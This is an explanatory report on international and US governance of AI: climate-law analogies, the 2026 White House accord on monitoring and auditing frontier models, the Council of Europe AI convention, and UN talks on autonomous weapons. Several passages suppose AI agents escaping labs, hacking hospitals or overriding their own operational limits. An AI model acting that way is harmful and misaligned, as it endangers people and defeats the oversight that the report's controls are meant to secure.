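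The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must use the means at its disposal to prevent the harm but does not have to succeed. Those means include regulating private companies, so a government that leaves its companies' emissions unregulated can be in breach. The duty applies even to states outside the climate treaties. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is very strong evidence of what the law is.

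In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. For AI, the equivalent duty would be to take reasonable care that labs on a state's territory do not cause serious harm abroad. Each published incident makes such harm more foreseeable and so raises the standard of care. If an AI agent from an American lab shut down a hospital in Chengdu after several similar escapes, the United States could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

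It is uncertain how far states' duty to prevent cross-border harm extends beyond physical and environmental damage, and some governments deny that it binds them in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on this, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. An opinion might establish that states must supervise frontier AI labs, but it could not set a capability threshold or create a body to inspect the labs. This route could also be slow, since 53 years passed between the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Court's climate opinion of 2025.

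### Technical standards with legal force

A treaty can give technical rules legal effect without states having to ratify each one, as in civil aviation. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the member states. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them object, although a state can depart from it by giving notice. In 1996 two airliners collided near Delhi, killing 349 people, and investigators found that one crew's poor English had contributed. In 2003 the Council adopted standards for the language skills of pilots and controllers, to apply from 2008.

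A body of this kind for AI would first need a founding treaty that gave it the power to set standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a way to avoid this, because its agreement on technical barriers to trade already binds both the United States and China. Since 1995 its members have had to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Peru used this requirement to challenge a European Union (EU) law that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines. A voluntary UN food standard allowed others, including Peru's. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled for Peru, and the EU had to change its law even though the standard had not become a treaty.

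If the ITU's benchmarking standard or a later one came to count as a relevant international standard, a country that required tests of AI products would need a good reason to use different ones. That would push countries towards common tests. It could also discourage stricter tests, because a country that wanted one would have to show that the international test was not good enough. The agreement deals with goods, so it may not cover AI that companies supply as an online service. Enforcement has also weakened, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, and a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing to it.

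### Commitments that stayed voluntary

These cases all ended in binding law, but not all voluntary commitments do. The Missile Technology Control Regime has been voluntary since seven Western-aligned countries set it up in 1987. Its members, now 35, agree to restrict exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but each decides on its own export licences. The regime has had some success, and Argentina gave up a missile programme under American pressure in the early 1990s, but it did not stop the North Korean or Iranian missile programmes. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the guidelines so that it could sell more large drones.

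The members had little reason to want a treaty, because they would have had to negotiate it with the countries they were refusing to supply, and those countries would have asked for something in return. Controls on AI chips are in much the same position. The United States and its allies can coordinate them through national export laws, and a treaty that included China would defeat much of their purpose.

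The UN's norms for cyberspace are a more discouraging example. In July 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One was that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Russia has called for a binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace, while the United States and its allies say existing law is enough and states should follow it. Neither side has persuaded the other. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, but, like Resolution 1540, it is aimed mainly at criminals.

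Governments seem much more willing to accept binding rules on criminals and terrorists than on their own security services. A treaty on the criminal misuse of AI would therefore be easier to get than one on military or intelligence uses.

### Does soft law prepare treaties or replace them?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the best-known case for soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They argued that soft law is easier to negotiate than a treaty, leaves states more of their sovereignty and lets them learn how burdensome a rule is before they commit to it. They thought it could be a step towards binding law but was often worth having for its own sake. The chemicals procedure fits this account well.

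Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack replied in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that the account holds when states want roughly the same thing. When powerful states disagree about who should gain, they use soft and binding texts against each other. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the United States relied on WTO law while the European Union promoted a biodiversity protocol more favourable to its restrictions. Binding law can also make soft law more contentious. Once WTO rules gave food standards legal weight, governments fought much harder over their wording.

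Each account applies to a different part of AI. Most governments would benefit from early warning of a rogue agent, so voluntary reporting could plausibly grow into a legal duty. Limits on frontier models affect who wins the AI race, and a non-binding text can substitute for law there. The Carolina Principles look like an example, since they give governments something to endorse while discouraging the creation of new regulators. The ITU's standards groups might also find it harder to agree if a WTO panel ever began to rely on their work. A sensible test of any new AI declaration is whether officials have to do something under it that a treaty could later require, such as filing a report or answering a hotline at night.

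### The American company accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control they accepted. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them hacking into other systems, and has an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

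The accord is not an international agreement, and American courts cannot enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the text sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. But the accord does acknowledge that turning its four steps into law may make sense, which makes it a fair test of whether company pledges can lead to law.

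The pledge has since become slightly more specific. On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the board committees is weaker. They "will aim to" convene them by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model.

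Company pledges have influenced legislation before. Sixteen months after companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their risk thresholds, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The pledge made the law easier to write and harder for the companies to oppose, since they already claimed to be doing most of what it required.

Several bills in Congress could do the same for the accord. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June, would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report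 certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would fill part of the gap over auditors.

A company that pays for audits has a reason to want a law requiring them, because its rivals would have to pay too. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But companies that help write the rules can also keep them narrow. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, and the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

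Trump may prefer the accord to any law, and he can veto a bill. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. A bill with Republican sponsors could get that many, but this is far from likely. If the accord does lead to a federal law, it could also affect other countries. The United States banned the main ozone-destroying chemicals from most aerosol sprays in 1978, and American producers later had good reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors.

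### Ratification at home

Even a treaty that the American president wants can fail in the Senate. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. In the new Senate, an AI treaty would need every Democrat and 11 Republicans. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, but in December 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people fell short of two-thirds, with 61 votes to 38. Many treaties never get a vote. The United States signed the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, for example, and still has not ratified it.

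For this reason presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements. These bind the United States under international law just as treaties do, although American law treats them differently. Congress can approve one by ordinary legislation in both chambers. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993, also by 61 votes to 38. A president can also act alone where the Constitution or an existing law gives enough authority. That authority would probably cover an agreement to exchange warnings through the incident channel. It would not cover significant limits on military AI, because a federal statute requires arms limits to go through the Senate as a treaty or through Congress as a law.

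Ratification is more predictable in China. The legislature's Standing Committee decides on important treaties, but the Communist Party controls the committee, so the real decision is made before the committee votes. The committee approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing. In the European Union, member governments and usually the European Parliament must approve a treaty, and national parliaments must also ratify it if it covers matters over which member states have kept authority.

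A domestic AI law could make it easier for the United States to join a binding treaty on AI. President Barack Obama joined the Minamata Convention, a 2013 treaty on mercury pollution, without asking the Senate, on the ground that existing American laws already allowed the government to carry it out. If Congress made audits and incident reports compulsory, a later president could join a treaty on AI incidents in the same way, but the next president could leave it. Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016, and the United States has since left it, rejoined it and left it again. The Senate's consent would not fully prevent this, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties that it approved. A federal law on AI, however, would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

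## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Slow ratification is also holding up the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and is the first treaty to set rules for how states use and regulate AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, so it is not yet in force.

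### Who negotiated it

Government negotiators started work in spring 2022, and the Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The EU also negotiated, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) contains the drafters' commentary. It is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant.

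The European Commission and the United States dominated the discussions, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), which summarises a study by the policy researcher Wade Hoxtell. Campaign groups were kept off the drafting committee at the United States' request, the political scientist Mahmoud Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*. China took no part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. The negotiators were therefore mostly governments that already agreed on much about human rights.

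### What parties must do

The convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) applies states' existing human rights duties to AI systems, from design to retirement. It is not intended to create new human rights. Parties must follow seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of these, a party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing data protection law sufficient does not have to pass a new one.

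The rules on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a benefits agency in Norway rejects a chronically ill woman's disability claim because of an AI model's assessment. If the treaty were in force for Norway, the government would have to ensure that the agency documented the system, that she could get enough information to contest the decision, and that she could complain to a competent authority. These duties cover only systems that significantly affect human rights, and each party decides which ones do. She could not take a breach of the AI convention to the European Court of Human Rights, because the Court applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

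Article 16, on risk and impact management, requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it finds incompatible with human rights. The convention itself does not ban any use of AI, whereas the EU's AI Act bans several, including some kinds of social scoring.

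Under Article 26, each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. An existing data protection authority could fill this role. The drafters would even accept a unit inside a government agency that supervises AI, provided it was sufficiently removed from the executive and legislature.

*The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a paper by London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, describes the convention's language as largely that of "encouragement and promotion rather than precisely drawn legal rights". That is a fair description of the principles but less so of the complaint procedure and the oversight body, because it would be relatively easy to tell whether a government had set them up.

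### How parties report to one another

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must describe what the party has done about AI in its public sector and in private companies. The Conference will decide the report's format.

Governments write these reports themselves, and the Conference has no inspectors to check them. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it cannot order a party to do anything. The drafters expect parties to consider its recommendations in good faith. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A government that had done nothing about private companies would still have to say so in its report or leave an obvious gap.

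### The choice over private companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the Norwegian benefits model. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which option it has chosen.

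The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three such declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles and obligations to companies, and the EU declared that it would do so by implementing the AI Act. Ukraine declared that it "shall take other appropriate measures with respect to the activities of private entities", without naming any. The other 18 signatories can still make this choice when they ratify.

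If a private bank used a model to reject the Norwegian woman's loan application, Norway would owe her the same protections as before, provided that the model significantly affected her rights. Ukraine could protect a customer in her position by other means. According to the explanatory report, those means need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. The White House could therefore argue that the accord it signed with six AI companies in September 2026 counts as an appropriate measure. The argument would be weak, because the accord is about controlling models and does not give a rejected borrower any way to complain.

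The EU's declaration adds little to what companies must do, since the AI Act binds them anyway. It would matter mainly if the EU later weakened the AI Act so far that the Act no longer met the convention's requirements, because the other parties could then object that the EU was breaking a treaty. But a party may amend its declaration at any time, so the EU could switch to "other appropriate measures". The convention forbids reservations, apart from one for federal states, but these declarations let a government narrow its commitment much as a reservation would.

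The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The drafters reply that every party has a duty to address private-sector risks, and that they expect governments which choose the looser option to develop their approach over time. The assembly's argument is stronger, because if voluntary measures can satisfy this duty, other parties would find it very hard to show that a government had done too little.

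In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors partly to states having negotiated it in the Council of Europe. Like other human rights treaties, the convention reaches companies through governments' duty to protect people. The structure of Article 3 was therefore familiar to the negotiators, even if leaving the choice of measures to governments was a concession.

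### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The party must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The exemption depends on an activity's purpose rather than on who carries it out, so it can cover a private company working for an intelligence service.

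The drafters tried to keep this exemption narrow. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for non-security purposes. The convention would apply to police using facial recognition to find a burglar, but probably not to an intelligence service using the same software to follow a suspected foreign agent. The difficult case is a government that scans the faces at a protest and calls this national security. National courts or the European Court of Human Rights might rule against the government under other laws, but no body under the AI convention could overrule it.

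The fourth paragraph excludes national defence entirely. Its wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which put defence outside the organisation's work. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that governments refuse to accept limits on military AI, and they are discussing such limits in separate UN talks. The national security exemption is better evidence of reluctance, because the statute did not require it.

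### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. As of 23 October, the Dutch database listed no further signatures or ratifications.

| Year of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union (ratified May 2026), Israel, United States |
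| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | None |

A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, so they are presumably included because the EU's signature covers them.

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after five states have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. If that condition were met on 10 March 2027, the three months would end on 10 June and the convention would enter into force on 1 July. The first reports would be due by July 2029. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, the day after the date of the database's list, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

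Ratification by the EU counts towards the required five but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed for itself, and they may leave the matter to the EU. The three ratifications would then have to come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The target is therefore well within reach if a few governments want it.

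At the signing in 2024, the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped for quick ratifications, according to *UK and US among first signatories of global AI treaty*. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives several reasons for the delay. Parliaments need time, and some governments may fear that the Conference of the Parties will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while their competitors make no commitments. The article also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh describes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government can improve its reputation by signing and put off the burden of complying. Until they ratify, signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty requires very little of them.

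### What the exemptions bought

Javadi thinks the United States might have left the talks if the treaty had not included the choice over private companies, which it and its non-European allies wanted. He says the US position followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which in his account covered only federal agencies. But the order also required developers of the largest models to report to the government, so the Biden administration was willing to regulate companies at home to some extent, though less willing to accept treaty rules on how to do it.

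Hoxtell expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit what the convention achieves, although he also thinks the compromises opened it to more countries and made it easier to adapt to new technology. Canada and Japan signed within six months, which supports his point about broader participation. But the main concession was meant to bring in the United States, and an administration that rejects "globalist regulation" is very unlikely to ratify the convention. The other parties would then be left with a weaker text and no US participation.

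The convention shows that states can agree on the text of a binding AI treaty. Fifty-seven states and the EU negotiated it in about two years, and it contains real duties for public authorities. It is much weaker evidence that states will accept being bound. The only party to ratify had already passed a stricter domestic law, so the treaty has not yet led any government to accept a duty it did not already have.

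The convention is also an uncertain guide to what the UN could do. Javadi expected agreement to be harder there because UN members disagree about far more. In 2024 he still thought it plausible that the UN would adopt a strict binding text, which the leading AI powers would refuse to join. The Global Digital Compact turned out to be soft law. Javadi would still prefer a strong treaty with fewer parties, who could then try to persuade other states to join. If the Council of Europe had taken that course, it might have produced a treaty close to the AI Act, joined by a few of the EU's neighbours but probably not signed by the United States or Japan.

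### Catastrophic risks

The convention has no capability threshold, no limit on training and no duty to report a dangerous model. Its risk management rules cover risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party could reasonably treat the risk of an AI disaster that kills thousands of people as a threat to the right to life, and require labs to test for it under Article 16. The text does not clearly oblige a party to do this, and a party that chose "other appropriate measures" for companies could leave the testing to the labs.

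Article 3 also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that a lab kept on its own servers would therefore usually fall outside the treaty. But if the lab gave an unreleased agent open internet access and the agent could break into a hospital's records, the treaty would arguably apply under the exception for risky testing. A government could still keep the project outside the treaty by running it for national security.

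The passage that comes closest to addressing loss of control is in the convention's explanatory report. For systems whose decisions affect human rights, the report recommends, where appropriate, operational limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that responds to its human operator. This describes well what safety researchers want from an AI agent. But it is advice in a commentary, given as an example of how to protect people affected by a system's decisions.

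The information-sharing rule in Article 25 may be more useful. It requires parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, on AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research, and it applies despite the research exemption. Parties could use it as the basis for a protocol on incident reporting. China could not easily join such a protocol because it took no part in negotiating the convention. States in that position can join the convention only by invitation, after it has entered into force and with the consent of every party.

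## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence. Governments discuss limits on military AI mainly in UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva since 2014. These talks are the longest test so far of whether discussion in an international body leads to binding rules on a use of AI. On 21 November 2026, the 128 participating states gave themselves two more years to write "an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

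An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The Turkish broadcaster Anews explains that the person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A landmine arguably fits this definition even though it contains no AI, but a drone whose operator decides when to fire does not. Governments are worried now because AI lets weapons search for targets over a wide area where civilians may be present.

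### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would therefore not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

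The CCW works by consensus, so either country can still block a protocol there. States can also use the consensus rule to block procedural decisions. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes delegations refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting on informal meetings.

A state can have reason to block a protocol it would be free to ignore, because the protocol would give allies, campaigners and courts a standard for judging every army, including those of states that do not join. Over time, the protocol could also contribute to customary international law.

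### From a human rights report to an agreed text

Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, raised the issue in a 2013 report, and the CCW's members took it up the following year, as Renata Dwan told Goldberg. In 2017 they moved the discussion to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but could not agree on a report in 2021. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, India and Cuba in particular objected to most of the draft, so the chair could issue it only as a personal summary.

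By 2022, the United States and five allies had proposed voluntary "principles and good practices", while ten other participants, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, had proposed a roadmap to a new protocol. The following year, both camps agreed that the group would write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. This let states work on one text while disagreeing about its purpose, but it postponed that decision, the hardest one, by three years.

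Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, 66 of them CCW members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of armed conflict applies to it, and require the control and human judgment needed to comply with that law. They also cover ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

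The description depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the group that what a system was designed for makes no difference. If an officer identifies a particular column of tanks and sends a missile to attack it, the missile can pick its own aim points within that column without counting as an autonomous weapon. A drone does count if the officer tells it to find tanks of a certain type anywhere in a valley and it decides which ones to attack.

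The agreement on human control required much greater concessions. A year earlier, Australia, Germany, Britain and others had supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called the term subjective, and the United States said it was new and not a legal requirement. Austria complained after the final session that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how people should exercise control in practice.

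Turkey agreed to the report only after stating for the record that "must" in the text restates each state's existing duties, and that it did not accept the wording as settled customary law. The group therefore agreed on what these weapons are, which American delegates said it had long been unable to do, but did not agree on any new obligation.

### The arguments for and against new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants to ban some autonomous weapons but not all. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, points out that warships have long carried systems that fire at incoming missiles by themselves, and he considers the risk fairly limited at sea, against missiles that are easy to recognise. He calls for a ban on two kinds of weapon, in an interview reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous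 weapons*: those whose behaviour is unpredictable and those that target people. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) would allow the remaining weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank, but not a school that soldiers had occupied.

Some of the ICRC's reasons are practical. A soldier may surrender after the weapon has been activated but before it fires, and a munition that homes in on radar may hit a radar mounted on a building that civilians use. Better sensors could reduce such errors, but the ICRC also has a moral objection that does not depend on accuracy. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who dies is not a problem "you can fix with better technology". A government that doesn't share this view will want evidence of harm instead.

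Treaty supporters add that the existing law leaves too much unsettled. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups warned in a joint statement that accountability would erode. Hinds notes that the law still holds the commander responsible. But a prosecutor would usually have to show what the commander knew or intended, which is harder when nobody could predict what the weapon would do.

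Russia replied in September that the law of armed conflict already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own methods of control. American delegates were more conciliatory. They wanted a multi-year mandate to work out how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about each army's practices.

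Russia is right that existing law applies, and the treaty's supporters agree. But that law doesn't specify how much human supervision is enough, so two armies could follow it in good faith and field very different weapons. The claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm is plausible for some systems, such as a missile that can abort its attack when a bus drives into view, but it doesn't justify keeping weapons whose effects nobody can foresee.

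Both countries also have a military reason. A drone that can finish an attack alone still works after the enemy jams its radio link, and such jamming is constant in Ukraine. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments went to the November conference with two proposals for a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days and a deadline of 2028. A clear majority backed Schialer's slower plan early in the week.

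Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed available.

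| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
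| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference announced its agreement an hour later. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The agreement's wording does leave it open, and the group's task is now to write an instrument rather than a list of elements, which is some progress. But either Russia or the United States can still veto the recommendation in 2028 and any protocol after that.

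Countries that wanted a treaty softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). These countries had no other negotiation ready to start if this one failed, so their opponents had little to lose by holding out.

### Who blocked what

The reports agree that Russia was the most obstructive but differ on who else was to blame. Løvold's headline names Russia and the United States together. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian's diplomatic sources said that Russia was filibustering in bad faith while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept.

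Other governments also resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that these included Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. The Guardian leaves out Israel and adds France and Germany, and Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, which draws partly on Le Monde, adds India. The public record supports some of these names better than others. In September, Turkey said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and India asked for more time to deliberate. France said that month that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in November it called for a document with binding and non-binding parts, which puts it between the supporters and opponents of binding rules.

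The accounts are easier to reconcile if the word "negotiate" is considered separately from the promise of a binding result. Russia opposed the word until the end, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But by about 2:00, before Russia won its last concessions, the majority had already dropped the promise of a binding protocol from the text to win over the United States as well as Russia. Without Russia, the conference would probably have agreed to negotiations, but would still have left open whether the result would be binding.

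The Guardian also lists China among the states willing to accept a new protocol. China gave up nothing by signalling this while Russia and the United States were blocking one, so its stated willingness is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real negotiation.

### Why blinding lasers were easier

The same forum has banned a new weapon before under the same consensus rule. In October 1995 it adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, which entered into force in 1998. States that join may not use such lasers or transfer them to anyone. Such lasers already existed, and a Chinese manufacturer had shown one at an arms fair that year. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before the vote. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the protocol.

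The consensus rule therefore cannot fully explain the failure on autonomous weapons. No army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, whereas armies already use weapons with some autonomy and expect to need more of them. The laser ban also covered only weapons designed to blind, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded a soldier by accident. The experts' description of autonomous weapons covers any system with the relevant capability, whatever it was designed to do. That includes a warship's missile defences, so negotiators would still have to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

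The forum's record since 1995 is poor. Its last new protocol dates from 2003 and deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Treaties made outside the forum

Governments have twice avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed on only modest limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited willing states to conclude a full ban on antipersonnel mines within about a year. The negotiators could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

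Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode on landing and can go off later when a civilian picks one up. After another CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway opened talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in that treaty, said in November that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, the time the cluster munitions talks took.

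In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but about 50 states refused it because they had already agreed on a stricter treaty outside the CCW. The supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had no such treaty to fall back on in November.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither ban. The landmine treaty still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared, and the United States hardly used any for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The effect was weakest where states felt most threatened. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, mainly because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined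 it.

### What a treaty without the main producers could do

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

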